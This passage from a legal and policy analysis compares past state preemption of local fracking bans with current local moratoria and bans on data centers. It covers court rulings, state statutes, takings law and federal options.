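New York and Colorado reached opposite results on local bans even though both states' laws sought to prevent waste and protect correlative rights. Under Colorado's law, a ban caused waste because it left recoverable gas in the ground. In New York, Graffeo read "waste" as a technical term for inefficient drilling, so a ban on drilling did not cause it. In 1978, New York's legislature had also replaced a policy to "foster, encourage and promote" oil and gas development with one to "regulate" it, while Colorado's act still called for maximum efficient production. The courts started from different presumptions too. New York courts strike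 down a zoning law only if the legislature has clearly expressed an intent to override it.

The ruling did not protect towns from the legislature, which Graffeo wrote undisputedly had the right to remove their power. The legislature never did so, and the state's own fracking ban, announced that December, left it little reason to.

Pennsylvania's towns got stronger protection from their state constitution. In 2012 the legislature passed Act 13, which required municipalities to allow drilling in all zoning districts, including residential ones. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013). The leading opinion relied on the state's Environmental Rights Amendment, which gives people a right to clean air and pure water and makes the state a trustee of its natural resources. Only a plurality of the justices joined that opinion, and another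 justice supplied the deciding vote, reasoning that the law denied property owners due process.

Robinson Township's is the only one of these cases in which judges overturned a legislature's decision to preempt. Few other states could follow it. When Longmont's supporters cited it in Colorado, the court replied that Pennsylvania's amendment was relatively rare and that Colorado's constitution had nothing equivalent. The ruling gave Pennsylvania's towns back control over where wells could go, but they still could not ban drilling outright, because the state's planning law requires each municipality to leave room for the reasonable development of minerals.

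### Powers that Colorado and California gave back

The Colorado rulings interpreted a statute, so the legislature could reverse their effect by changing it. It did so in April 2019 with Senate Bill 181, a few months after voters defeated Proposition 112, a measure to keep new wells farther from homes. Governor Jared Polis, who signed the bill, had filed a brief in the Fort Collins case as a congressman. The new law required the state's regulator to put health and safety first and allowed local governments to set stricter drilling rules than the state's. It also included industry-backed provisions against "overly restrictive setbacks, delays or de facto bans", as Hernandez-Arthur notes.

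Those provisions limited the power cities regained. Supporters of Longmont's ban asked a court to revive it under the new law, and in 2020 a Boulder County judge refused. Colorado localities may now regulate drilling much more strictly than in 2016, but their rules must be necessary and reasonable. Counties that want drilling have also used the law. Weld County, which produces most of the state's oil, set up its own permitting office.

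California went further with Assembly Bill 3233, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. The law lets cities and counties limit or prohibit oil and gas operations, including particular methods, regardless of other state law. The legislature passed it in direct response to the Monterey ruling, and it took effect in January 2025. It also mattered for Los Angeles, where a judge had relied on the same ruling earlier in September 2024 to strike down an ordinance that would have phased out drilling across the city. But AB 3233 only permits local bans, and in 2025 the legislature, worried about refinery closures and fuel prices, passed a law to speed approval of new wells in Kern County, the center of California's oil industry.

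| Case or law | Year | Legal ground | Outcome | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas (HB 40) | 2015 | Express preemption by a new statute | City repealed its ban | HB 40 forbids bans and limits other local rules |
| *Longmont*, Colorado | 2016 | Operational conflict with the state oil and gas act | Ban void | Ban not revived, but SB 181 allows stricter local rules |
| *Fort Collins*, Colorado | 2016 | Operational conflict; five years was too long for a pause | Moratorium void | Would have expired in 2018 |
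| *Morrison v. Beck Energy*, Ohio | 2015 | Conflict with state drilling permits | Local permit, fee, bond and hearing rules void | State controls permits; the ruling left ordinary zoning undecided |
| *SWEPI v. Mora County*, New Mexico | 2015 | U.S. Constitution; conflict with the state oil and gas act | Ban void | Ban void |
| *Chevron v. Monterey County*, California | 2023 | Conflict with the state regulator's power to allow drilling methods | Bans on new wells and wastewater disposal void | AB 3233 allows new local bans |
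| *Wallach v. Dryden*, New York | 2014 | State law did not clearly override zoning | Ban upheld | Towns keep the power; the state also bans fracking |
| *Robinson Township*, Pennsylvania | 2013 | State constitution | State override of zoning void | Towns control where wells go |
| SB 181, Colorado | 2019 | New statute | More local power | In force, with limits on de facto bans |
| AB 3233, California | 2024 | New statute | Local bans allowed | In force since January 2025 |

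### Do outright bans invite preemption?

One reading of this record is that towns should not have tried to ban fracking at all. Austin Zwick (2026) applies it to data centers in *Something Wired This Way Comes*, published in August in the *Journal of the American Planning Association*. Zwick did fieldwork with municipal planners in five states above the Marcellus Shale, the gas formation beneath much of Appalachia. He argues that data centers burden towns much as fracking did, and that in both cases towns pay for the infrastructure while states collect the revenue. He therefore recommends that planners treat data centers as heavy industry and regulate them with the specific tools that fracking towns developed. In his account, outright bans lead states to preempt them, while targeted regulation has lasted.

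Longmont is the best evidence for him, because the city tried both regulation and a ban in the same year. In July 2012, four months before the vote on the ban, the city council restricted new wells in residential areas, required groundwater monitoring and limited noise. The state and the industry association sued over these rules as well. In October 2014, when the ban was already losing in court, they dropped the case against the rules and agreed never to challenge them again, according to *Colorado Supreme Court Overturns Longmont's Fracking Restrictions*, the city's statement after the 2016 ruling. The plaintiffs, the city and the state law were the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome probably came from the rules themselves.

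Denton's ban supports Zwick in another way, because it also led to restrictions on other cities. HB 40 restricted hundreds of Texas cities that had drilling ordinances but had never banned fracking. A narrower bill by Senator Konni Burton would only have prohibited local fracking bans, but it never got a hearing. Once Denton's ban had given legislators a reason to act, they also limited local rules that had existed for decades.

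But those rules were of the moderate kind Zwick recommends, and that did not protect them. Munroe Falls also lost its moderate rules, which required a fee, a bond and a hearing, to a law that Ohio had passed in 2004, before the fracking boom reached the state. In *Local Governments' Lost Voice in Energy Decisions* (2016), the law professor Hannah Wiseman sorted states by how far their preemption went. Colorado's rulings and a county court decision in West Virginia overrode only bans or long moratoria. Louisiana, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas also curtailed ordinary local controls. In Louisiana, a federal appeals court would not let Shreveport keep wells at least 1,000 feet from its drinking water supply.

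States have also preempted bans before any of their towns had passed one. In 2021, Ohio's legislature barred cities and counties from banning natural gas hookups, in anticipation of local bans, according to *Striking a Balance* (2026), a paper from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank that approves of the law. E&E News' *Capital control* reports that more than half the states now have similar laws. A town in one of these states could lose its power to ban hookups because of a ban passed elsewhere, even if its own rules were cautious.

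Dryden is harder for Zwick to explain, since New York is a Marcellus state and its towns' bans outlasted every legal challenge. But the state was holding up drilling for its own review, so New York, unlike Texas, had no large shale industry with wells, workers and tax payments to defend. Dryden shows that a ban can survive in court when the statute does not override local zoning, but not that it could survive a legislature determined to remove it. Longmont comes closer to a fair test of Zwick's advice, though it is one city in a state whose judges were willing to protect ordinary land-use rules.

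Whether Zwick's advice is useful also depends on what a town wants. Longmont's surviving rules kept wells out of neighborhoods and allowed them elsewhere. In Texas, the legal presumption in favor of older ordinances applies only to those that have let drilling continue. Rules like these last partly because companies can work under them. They may best suit a town that wants a quieter data center farther from its houses, but they do much less for a campaign that wants fewer data centers built.

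## Challenges to local data center restrictions

Oil and gas companies won most of their cases against local fracking bans by pointing to a state drilling law. Few states license data centers in as much detail as they license wells. A developer fighting a local restriction therefore often has to argue that the town lacked the power to pass it, passed it improperly, or owes the developer money.

### Where local authority comes from

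Each state has a general *police power* to protect health, safety and welfare, and all fifty have given part of it to local governments through zoning laws. Since *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Ohio village's zoning, courts have deferred to local zoning decisions whose merits are "fairly debatable". A council therefore rarely has to prove that data centers cause harm, but it does have to show that the state gave it the power it used.

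Local governments can more easily establish legal authority for a permanent rule than for a pause. A ban or a size cap is usually an ordinary change to the zoning code. A moratorium suspends existing rules, and a state may let a town write zoning but not suspend it. In a survey of all fifty states, current to April 2026, Bommarito found at least 13 with statutes that expressly allow moratoria and set terms for them. Indiana is one of the 13, but its 2025 law covers only electricity generation. At least five Indiana counties have paused data centers anyway, presumably under more general powers.

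Most other states have no such statute. Local governments there rely on powers that courts read into zoning laws, home rule or the police power, and judges decide case by case whether a moratorium was reasonable. By April 2026, localities in Ohio, Michigan and Georgia, none of which has a moratorium statute, had adopted a total of 93 moratoriums. No Ohio appeals court has ruled directly on whether a moratorium is valid, and no Michigan appeals court has upheld one longer than six months.

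The highest courts in two states have ruled out local moratoria. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that the power to enact zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it. Virginia's Supreme Court struck down Fairfax County's freeze on new site plans in 1975 because the legislature had never authorized one. Neither ruling prevents a local government from changing its zoning permanently, as Loudoun County, Virginia, did. According to McGuireWoods, a 2026 Pennsylvania policy also requires a data center to get the local government's consent before the state will grant its permits.

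| State | Power to pause development | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Express statute | 45 days at first, two years in total; needs a four-fifths vote |
| Wisconsin | Express statute | 12 months plus one six-month extension; county boards cannot use it |
| Minnesota | Express statute | 12 months, extendable to about 30 |
| Vermont | Express statute | Two years, and the town may reenact it |
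| Michigan | Implied | No appeals court has upheld more than six months |
| Georgia | Implied | Must be reasonable and respect vested rights |
| New Jersey | Almost none | Mainly a certified, imminent danger to health, for up to six months |
| Pennsylvania, Virginia | None | Permanent zoning changes remain available |
| West Virginia | None over data centers that the state has certified | State law overrides local rules |

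### How developers attack a restriction

Courts most often strike down moratoria because of faulty procedure, according to Bommarito. Most states require public notice, a hearing and written findings that explain why the pause is necessary. Some also require a council to pass a new ordinance to suspend an existing one. A South Carolina appeals court voided a pause on building permits in 1993 because the council had adopted it by a simple motion. Georgia's supreme court, however, has allowed less formal pauses. Once a pause is in place, the locality must do the work the pause was meant to allow. Minnesota's supreme court held in 1976 that a town must study the problem promptly and adopt new rules soon afterward.

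Many localities pass moratoria that are vulnerable to these challenges. Bommarito analyzed the texts of 348 moratoria and found that 59 percent did not define the use they restricted, 77 percent included no exemptions, and only about one in five contained the detailed findings that courts expect. Without a definition, a developer can argue that its project falls outside the moratorium, or that the moratorium is so vague that it would also cover a hospital's server room. The sample includes moratoria on solar, wind and battery projects, so the figures for data centers alone may differ. A council can usually replace a badly drafted moratorium with a better one, but in the meantime a developer may be able to file an application and, in some states, acquire vested rights.

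Vested rights also make missing exemptions matter, because a pause that exempts nothing covers projects that already hold permits, and their owners have the strongest grounds to sue. Chatham County, North Carolina, faces a claim of this kind from ECO TIP West. Many of the counties that acted in 2026 had no data center project on record, so they probably face few such claims. In Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, developers went further and asked a court to order automatic approval of two proposed data centers. The judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 and let the county continue its review, according to *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026).

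A developer can also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires governments to pay for property they take. A regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must pay if a rule permanently removes all economic use of land. A data center ban would seldom do that, since the owner could still farm the land or build a warehouse on it.

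In other cases, courts use a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They weigh how much value the owner lost, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the rule applies generally or singles out particular owners. Owners win a small minority of these cases. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners sued over two successive moratoria that had stopped building near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking and that courts should apply the *Penn Central* test, because the land still has value for future use. The majority added that a pause of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

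A typical one-year moratorium is fairly safe under this standard, but some localities have adopted much longer ones. Harvey County, Kansas, adopted a moratorium in January 2026 that runs to the end of 2028, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. That is longer than the Tahoe moratoria. The same guide recommends short moratoria that exempt existing applications and allow exceptions for hardship.

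The last constitutional argument is unequal treatment. If a county approves one data center and then imposes a moratorium as soon as a second developer applies, the second developer can claim that the county singled it out for no rational reason. Residents often organize against a particular project, so the public record of a moratorium may contain evidence for this claim.

### Hill County's pause

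A developer does not have to win any of these arguments if the threat of a large damages award is enough to make a local government back down. In May 2026, Hill County, in rural North Texas, paused data centers for up to a year, apparently the first county in the state to do so. On May 27, RCM Hill, which had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for a data center, sued for $100 million in federal court in Austin. It argued that the county had exceeded its lawful powers and that the pause threatened the company's ability to meet the state's conditions for connecting to the grid.

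On June 4 the commissioners voted unanimously to drop the moratorium. They replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026). No judge had ruled on the suit. RCM Hill's argument about the county's powers was strong, because Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. Its claim for damages looks weaker, at least as a takings claim, since the pause had lasted only a few weeks. But a rural county has to consider the cost of defending a $100 million suit as well as its chance of losing.

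County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county government, still called the moratorium a success. He said that some of the less desirable projects had left the county, and that the pause had given officials time to write the checklist and learn about projects they hadn't known of. He also thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground because it relied on existing state statutes. The new policies require large projects to disclose more about their plans, according to Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*. Even with this information, the county probably cannot refuse a project.

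Other Texas counties have run into the same problem. *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) described developers' legal challenges as making local efforts difficult. Hood County's commissioners withdrew a proposed moratorium after Paul Bettencourt, a Republican who chairs the state Senate's local government committee, asked Attorney General Ken Paxton whether counties could adopt one. The county was still waiting for an answer on August 11. By then, according to *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026), the industry had given thousands of dollars to Paxton's U.S. Senate campaign. An attorney general's opinion does not bind Texas courts, but it would affect the legal advice that every county receives.

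### San Marcos's ban

Texas cities have much more power than counties. On June 16, 2026, the city council of San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, voted 4 to 3 to define data centers in its zoning code and prohibit them in every district. San Marcos was the first Texas city to pass such a ban, according to *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* (Ma, 2026). It is one of the state's 352 home-rule cities, and land-law experts told Ma that its ban had a better chance in court than a county's.

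Bettencourt said he would challenge the ban under two state laws. One is House Bill 2559, passed in 2025, which limits cities' power to impose indefinite moratoriums on certain kinds of development. The other is a 2023 statute, called the Death Star law by opponents, which bars cities from passing rules that contradict state law.

Neither law clearly covers the ban. San Marcos amended its zoning rather than suspending it, so Bettencourt would have to persuade a court that a permanent exclusion counts as a moratorium. Colorado's supreme court did the reverse when it treated Fort Collins's five-year fracking moratorium as a ban. Under the 2023 law, a challenger would probably have to identify a state rule that the ban contradicts, which is harder than it was with fracking. San Marcos can also invoke the presumption in favor of home-rule cities that might have saved Denton's ban. The 2023 law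 may have weakened that presumption, but the city has a plausible defense. The greater danger is that the legislature will pass a law aimed at the ban, as it did after Denton's vote.

No developer had proposed a data center inside San Marcos when the council voted, although at least two had proposed sites in the surrounding county. The ban is therefore easier to defend, since no company can claim vested rights or large losses, but it also stopped no known project. Hays County, which governs land outside the city, could pass only a nonbinding resolution asking for a pause. Developers plan at least 248 data centers in Texas, nearly half of them outside any city, according to *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Texas city passed a similar ban and won in court, those sites would remain open to development unless the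 state gave counties more power.

### State preemption since 2025

West Virginia has gone furthest in overriding local rules. Its House Bill 2014, signed in April 2025, covers data centers that the state's commerce department certifies as "high impact", along with the separate power grids that supply them. Counties and cities cannot apply zoning, noise or lighting rules to these projects or inspect their construction, although the projects must still meet the state building code. The Regulatory Review reported that legislators justified the law partly by competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. Bommarito calls the result "vacuum preemption", because the state removed local rules without writing comprehensive noise, water or environmental standards of its own, whereas Texas had a state drilling regulator when it overrode Denton's fracking ban.

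The law has caused a lasting dispute in Tucker County, a tourist area in the mountains. Fundamental Data plans to build a data center there with its own 1,656-megawatt gas plant, between the small towns of Thomas and Davis. In 2026, a residents' group, Tucker United, backed a bill to restore local control, but the bill stalled, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The House of Delegates passed a different bill, which required developers to tell the state if a project would harm nearby residents. Sixteen members voted against it, arguing that it did nothing to restore local oversight.

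Bommarito thought that West Virginia's law might prove politically unsustainable, but it has survived so far. Legislators rejected attempts to restore local control in February 2026 (Mountain State Spotlight, *West Virginians asked for more local control over data centers*, 2026). In August Governor Patrick Morrisey published a plan that promised communities a voice, but no law backs its key principles (Johnson, *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*, 2026). By late October local governments were still demanding oversight while the state kept signing agreements with developers (Johnson, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*, 2026). Restoring a local power may be harder than keeping it, because residents must win a majority in the legislature that removed it.

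As of April 2026, Bommarito found no other state that had fully preempted local rules on data centers. Several have passed weaker limits on local governments, such as deadlines for processing permits and restrictions on the reasons for refusing them, according to The Regulatory Review. Arizona's House narrowly passed a bill to stop counties from blocking small nuclear reactors, which could power data centers.

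Most state proposals on data center siting would preserve or expand local authority, according to a July 2026 survey for legislators, the North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). Florida's Senate Bill 484 lets communities deny large data centers or set stricter standards for them. South Dakota's Senate Bill 135 bars the state from preempting local limits or prohibitions, though a later legislature could repeal it.

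Legislators have also become less interested in attracting the industry. For *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026), a researcher who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group reviewed 473 data center bills from the latest state and federal sessions. About 11 percent would have created or increased incentives, down from 32 percent in the previous year's review. Of the 47 bills that had passed by the end of July, 16 imposed new regulations and 9 cut existing incentives.

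The plans announced for 2027 mostly concern new limits on data centers:

- In Virginia, a state senator who represents part of Loudoun County has filed a bill for a three-year pause on approving any new data center, as Thompson (2026), in *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*, reported. The state would then impose the kind of pause that its localities cannot.
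- New Mexico lawmakers plan a moratorium bill, according to Davis (2026), in *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*.
- Colorado legislators are drafting a moratorium on hyperscale sites and, separately, possible tax incentives. At least 18 municipalities there have their own pauses, according to Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026).
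- Tennessee's legislature will return to the subject in January. Local leaders there complain that state law ties their hands, as Focal News' *Tennessee Lawmakers to Weigh Data Center Rules as Local Governments Push Back* (2026) reported.

Texas is harder to predict. *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reports that members of both parties want limits on the water and power that data centers use, but that state leaders disagree about what to do. Governor Greg Abbott has promised legislation to make data centers pay for their grid connections, while Bettencourt wants to stop cities from banning data centers, and the legislature could do both.

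### Will states override local bans?

Zwick expects outright bans on data centers to provoke preemption, as Denton's fracking ban did. Other industries offer some support for that forecast. Local restrictions on solar and wind farms built up over more than a decade, and since 2022 at least 20 states have limited local control over where solar farms can go. Illinois now forbids counties to ban commercial solar and wind farms in farming and industrial districts. At least five states have also protected cryptocurrency mines, a kind of data center, from special local rules. Bommarito suggests that data center moratoria may follow the same path as solar restrictions, with scattered local measures leading to a state response.

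Christian Britschgi, who writes about land use for the libertarian magazine Reason, argued in September 2026 that states will not override local restrictions on data centers. Advocates of new housing have had some success by moving decisions from towns to state governments, because neighbors have stronger reasons to oppose a building than state legislators do. That strategy needs a state government that wants the building. Britschgi writes that a year earlier, most people had no opinion on data centers and the rest were evenly split. Large majorities now oppose having one in their community, and governors who once courted the industry have issued orders against it. McGuireWoods reports that 70 percent of Americans oppose local construction, well above the opposition in the 2025 polls.

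The legislation of 2026 supports Britschgi's view. But most legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer, and Texas's did not hold one that year. Legislators therefore had little chance to respond to the 2026 wave of local restrictions, and almost none to respond to the November votes. Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban within about six months of the city's vote, so the 2027 sessions will be a much better test.

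Fewer states will probably preempt local data center restrictions than preempted fracking bans. Data centers have fewer local beneficiaries than Texas drilling did, and local votes on them are more widespread than votes on fracking were. Most of November's ballot questions were in places that had voted for Trump, so a Republican legislature that overrode local restrictions would be overruling many of its own voters.

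Ohio may provide the clearest evidence of whether states will override local data center restrictions. Its legislature has already overridden local rules on drilling and gas hookups, and its towns voted on more data center measures in 2026 than towns in any other state. If the legislature lets those results stand, Britschgi's forecast will look much stronger. The state has also frozen its tax incentives for data centers, according to McGuireWoods.

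Legislators could also pass a weaker law than West Virginia's. Michigan lets localities control the siting of large renewable energy projects only if their rules meet state standards. Otherwise, the state utility regulator can approve a project itself. No state had applied that model to data centers by April 2026. Such a law would preserve the moderate rules that Zwick recommends but end outright bans. It may be the easiest compromise to pass for a legislature that still wants the industry but faces angry voters.

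### Federal routes around local rules

Britschgi thinks that data centers still have some support in Washington, where politicians see them as a matter of national security. On August 31, 2026, President Trump called them the "Golden Goose" and said that communities that reject them would end up "backwards and poor". But his statements cannot override a town's zoning, and his administration has avoided the subject in its orders.

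Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, but it exempted state laws on data centers from that proposal. According to The Regulatory Review, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that this exemption is narrow. The order also directed federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", with no exemption for data centers. It told the commerce secretary to publish a list of state AI laws that the administration considers invalid. The list had not appeared by spring 2026, according to MultiState.

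An agency that used the funding threat against a data center restriction would have to treat a land-use rule as an AI law, which would be difficult with most restrictions. Bernard found that some activists oppose data centers because they oppose AI, but that this motive is almost absent from state bills, which deal with power, water and noise. Local zoning rules also rarely distinguish AI from other computing. A state that justified its restriction as a way to slow AI would make the agency's argument easier, so campaigners who want to limit AI have a legal reason to keep that aim out of the text of a restriction.

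Building on federal land is a second way for developers to get around local opposition. Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, and the administration has opened some of it to data centers. It is less clear how far this exemption covers a private company that leases the land. The company would still need electricity, water and roads, which often depend on state and local bodies.

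Congress has the most direct power over local restrictions, and Britschgi points to the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. That law left decisions about cell towers with local governments, but they may not effectively prohibit wireless service, discriminate unreasonably between companies, or refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal standards. They must act within a reasonable time and support any refusal with written evidence, and the company can challenge a refusal in court. A similar law for data centers could let towns regulate noise and setbacks but forbid bans and long moratoria.

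The case for such a law would be weaker in one respect, because a data center can serve the same customers from another county. A cell tower has to stand near the people who use it, so a town that refuses every tower cuts off its own residents and anyone passing through. No single refusal of a data center does comparable harm, so Congress would have to justify the law by the combined effect of many refusals, which some campaigners hope to achieve.

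By August 2026 Congress had passed none of the 43 data center bills introduced in its current session, according to Bernard. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed loosening federal rules for data centers that supply their own power, a change that would not in itself override a town's zoning. The proposal with the most support among congressional Republicans would make data centers pay for the power plants and grid connections they need. It would address one of the main local complaints and leave local and state governments to decide on each site.

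## How local opposition led to statewide fracking bans

Texas and Ohio overrode local fracking rules, but New York banned fracking across the whole state. Vermont had already done so, and Maryland, Washington and the commission that manages the Delaware River basin followed. None of these five places had a working shale gas industry when fracking was banned there. New York had the most gas and by far the most local bans, and its officials explained in writing how those bans affected their decision.

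### How an environmental review stopped drilling

New York's pause began with questions from people who mostly hoped to make money from gas. In early 2008, companies were offering landowners near the Pennsylvania border hundreds and then thousands of dollars an acre. In May, 300 farmers around the town of Sanford, who together controlled about 50,000 acres, agreed to a $90 million lease. *More on the history of New York's fracking ban* (Wilber 2014) describes the crowded town meetings that followed, which Tom Wilber covered as a local reporter. At one, a resident asked how emergency crews could prepare for a spill when companies did not fully disclose the chemicals in their fracking fluid. A state regulator replied that her agency did not expect significant emergencies. She gave similar assurances at other meetings, and her audiences grew more skeptical.

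That July the legislature passed a bill the industry wanted, which adapted the state's well-spacing rules to shale wells. Governor David Paterson signed it, but he also ordered the Department of Environmental Conservation to study high-volume fracking, the water-intensive kind used in shale, before issuing any permits. State law required the department to finish an environmental impact statement and respond to public comments before it could approve the drilling. This created a de facto moratorium, one not imposed by statute. It had no expiry date, so nobody had to vote to extend it. Supporters of drilling accepted the review because they expected it to take a year or less.

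Opponents prolonged the review by taking part in it. More than 1,000 people filled a school auditorium for the first hearing on the 2009 draft, and the department received more than 14,000 written comments in three months. In December 2010 Paterson vetoed a broader moratorium that the legislature had passed. He instead ordered a second draft and barred permits until the review was complete. In all, the department received more than 260,000 comments on the two drafts and the proposed regulations, according to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015).

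For most of this time, state officials still meant to allow fracking. Andrew Cuomo, who succeeded Paterson in January 2011, saw it as a source of jobs upstate. John Hanger, a former head of Pennsylvania's environmental agency, wrote in the blog post *Key Fact* (2011) that Cuomo's summer 2011 plan would have opened 85 percent of the gas in New York's part of the Marcellus Shale to drilling. Cuomo later favored allowing fracking only where local governments wanted it.

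### How town bans changed the state's calculation

Meanwhile, towns were passing restrictions of their own. In the law review article *No Fracking Way*, Caroline Cecot (2018) examined 688 towns in counties above shale. By the end of 2013, 57 had adopted bans and 123 had adopted moratoria, with some adopting both. More than half of these measures passed in 2012, the year trial courts first upheld the bans in Dryden and Middlefield.

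Most town moratoria had little legal effect. They usually lasted a year and would have stopped a well only if the state had lifted its own moratorium during that time. Cecot found that the best predictor of a town moratorium was the recycling rate in its county, which suggests that many were gestures of support for the movement. Bans were more closely tied to local risk. Towns were more likely to ban fracking if more residents drank from private wells, and less likely if companies had drilled there before. The count of more than 150 local restrictions that reporters often cited in 2014 therefore overstated how much land towns had closed to drilling.

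The department had asked state health officials in September 2012 to check whether its proposed safeguards were adequate, and their review took more than two years. During that time, in June 2014, New York's highest court upheld the Dryden and Middlefield bans, so a state permit would no longer be enough to drill in a town whose zoning banned wells.

On December 17, 2014, the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, told Cuomo's cabinet that fracking should not proceed because too little was known about its health risks. The environmental commissioner, Joseph Martens, then announced that he would prohibit it. He also gave economic reasons, and estimated that local bans and moratoria, together with the state's proposed rules, would leave only 37 percent of the Marcellus Shale in New York open to drilling, according to Barclay Damon's *NY's Ban on Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), a critical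 article from a law firm. Martens's figure can't be compared directly with Hanger's 85 percent, because Hanger's is a share of the gas and Martens's is a share of the shale's area. Martens's figure also combined the towns' restrictions with the state's, so it doesn't show how much the towns had closed on their own.

In its final impact statement, the Department of Environmental Conservation gave two reasons why local bans weakened the case for fracking. First, the bans reduced the expected benefits. The department had once projected 1,700 to 2,500 well applications in a peak year, but after the court ruling it could no longer predict the number. It expected far less income and employment than it had in 2011, partly because of what it called a "patchwork" of local laws. Second, much of the harm would remain. Trucks would still drive through towns that had refused wells, and companies would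 drill more intensively wherever they could.

Barclay Damon disputed both points. The firm argued that if companies drilled fewer wells, both the risks and the benefits would fall, and each well would still bring royalties to landowners and taxes to its town. It said the court ruling already protected towns that did not want fracking, so it gave the state no reason to forbid fracking in the others. The firm added that the local bans lay outside the "sweet spot", the area where companies most wanted to drill. Dokshin's finding that towns near proposed wells rarely passed restrictions supports that claim. The 37 percent left open probably contained a larger share of the gas worth drilling.

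The town bans therefore mattered more for the uncertainty they created than for the gas they kept in the ground. The ruling let any town close its land to drilling, even where a company had spent years buying leases. It could also have led to a compromise, since several towns along the border were rewriting their zoning to allow fracking. Wilber had been due to cover a meeting about this in Windsor on the evening the state ban was announced. The ban took away the choice that the court had given those towns six months earlier.

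### Gas prices and Cuomo's politics

The average price of gas fell during the review from more than $12 per million British thermal units in June 2008, when companies were competing for leases, to about $3.50 in December 2014. Labyrinth Consulting Services' *Marcellus Resource Assessment for New York* (April 2014), a study for the state's League of Women Voters, concluded from the output of Pennsylvania wells that New York's Marcellus gas was not worth extracting at $4.00 to $4.50. The head of the Marcellus Shale Coalition, an industry group, also thought that drilling was unlikely to take off soon even if the state allowed it, partly because of uncertainty about regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York will move to prohibit fracking* (2014).

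Wilber argues that low gas prices and the Dryden ruling made the ban politically easier. A ban in 2008 would have taken large checks away from landowners, but by 2014 few companies were still offering them.

Cuomo also had reasons to want the issue settled. Opponents of fracking followed him around the state for years, and Wilber reports that Cuomo called their effort the most effective political campaign he had seen. In the September 2014 Democratic primary, Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who supported a ban, won about a third of the vote against him. He was reelected in November and announced the ban six weeks later. Environmental groups had been planning a large protest at his next State of the State speech, according to Vermont Public's *New York Moves To Ban Fracking* (2014).

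Overall public opinion gave Cuomo less reason to act. A 2011 poll that Cecot cites found 41 percent of New Yorkers opposed to fracking and 38 percent in favor. Three years later the split was 48 to 43, according to Route Fifty's *New York State Moves to Ban Fracking* (2014). Neither poll found a majority opposed, but opponents were organized, and many belonged to the party whose support Cuomo needed.

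### From a commissioner's decision to a statute

Martens made the ban official on June 29, 2015, calling prohibition "the only reasonable alternative" in a 43-page findings statement, WAMC's *DEC On Fracking* (2015) reported. The ban had no time limit, but it rested on an agency's judgment that the science was too uncertain, and another administration could have judged differently. Martens later said the state might lift the ban after more studies and changes in technology, according to a news story reposted by Toxics Targeting, an environmental data firm in Ithaca whose owner campaigned against fracking.

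The legislature removed that possibility in April 2020, when it wrote the ban into law as part of the state budget. The statute prohibits permits for wells fracked with 300,000 gallons of water or more, but it did not cover fracking with carbon dioxide. In 2023 Southern Tier Solutions wrote to thousands of landowners near the Pennsylvania border, offering to lease their land and frack it with carbon dioxide instead. The legislature passed a bill to ban that method, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024. By then, sixteen years after Paterson's order, the state had still not approved a high-volume shale well.

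### Maryland, Vermont, Washington and the Delaware basin

Maryland considered much the same science as New York and at first reached the opposite conclusion. About one percent of the Marcellus Shale lies in the state, beneath its two westernmost counties. Governor Martin O'Malley ordered a study in 2011 that held up drilling for more than three years. The study concluded in late 2014 that strict rules could make the risks acceptable. Industry supporters, including the pro-drilling newsletter Marcellus Drilling News (2014), complained about the contrast with New York.

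O'Malley's successor, the Republican Larry Hogan, had campaigned in favor of fracking. The Democratic legislature passed a moratorium until October 2017, and in May 2015 Hogan let it become law without his signature. Campaigners used the two years to build support for a ban. Local governments passed their own bans, including Mountain Lake Park, a small town above the Marcellus, and Prince George's County, far from it outside Washington, D.C. In March 2017 the state House of Delegates passed a permanent ban by 97 votes to 40, enough to override a veto. Hogan endorsed the ban a week later and signed it in April. The state senator for the westernmost counties, also a Republican, opposed it. As in New York, the strongest support for a ban came from places with no gas to drill.

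Vermont and Washington gave up much less. In May 2012, Vermont became the first state to ban fracking, although it had no gas production and no company had proposed a shale well. Statewide environmental groups led the campaign and had little need for town-by-town organizing. Washington also had no commercial gas production when Governor Jay Inslee signed its ban in May 2019. Inslee was running for president at the time on a promise to fight climate change.

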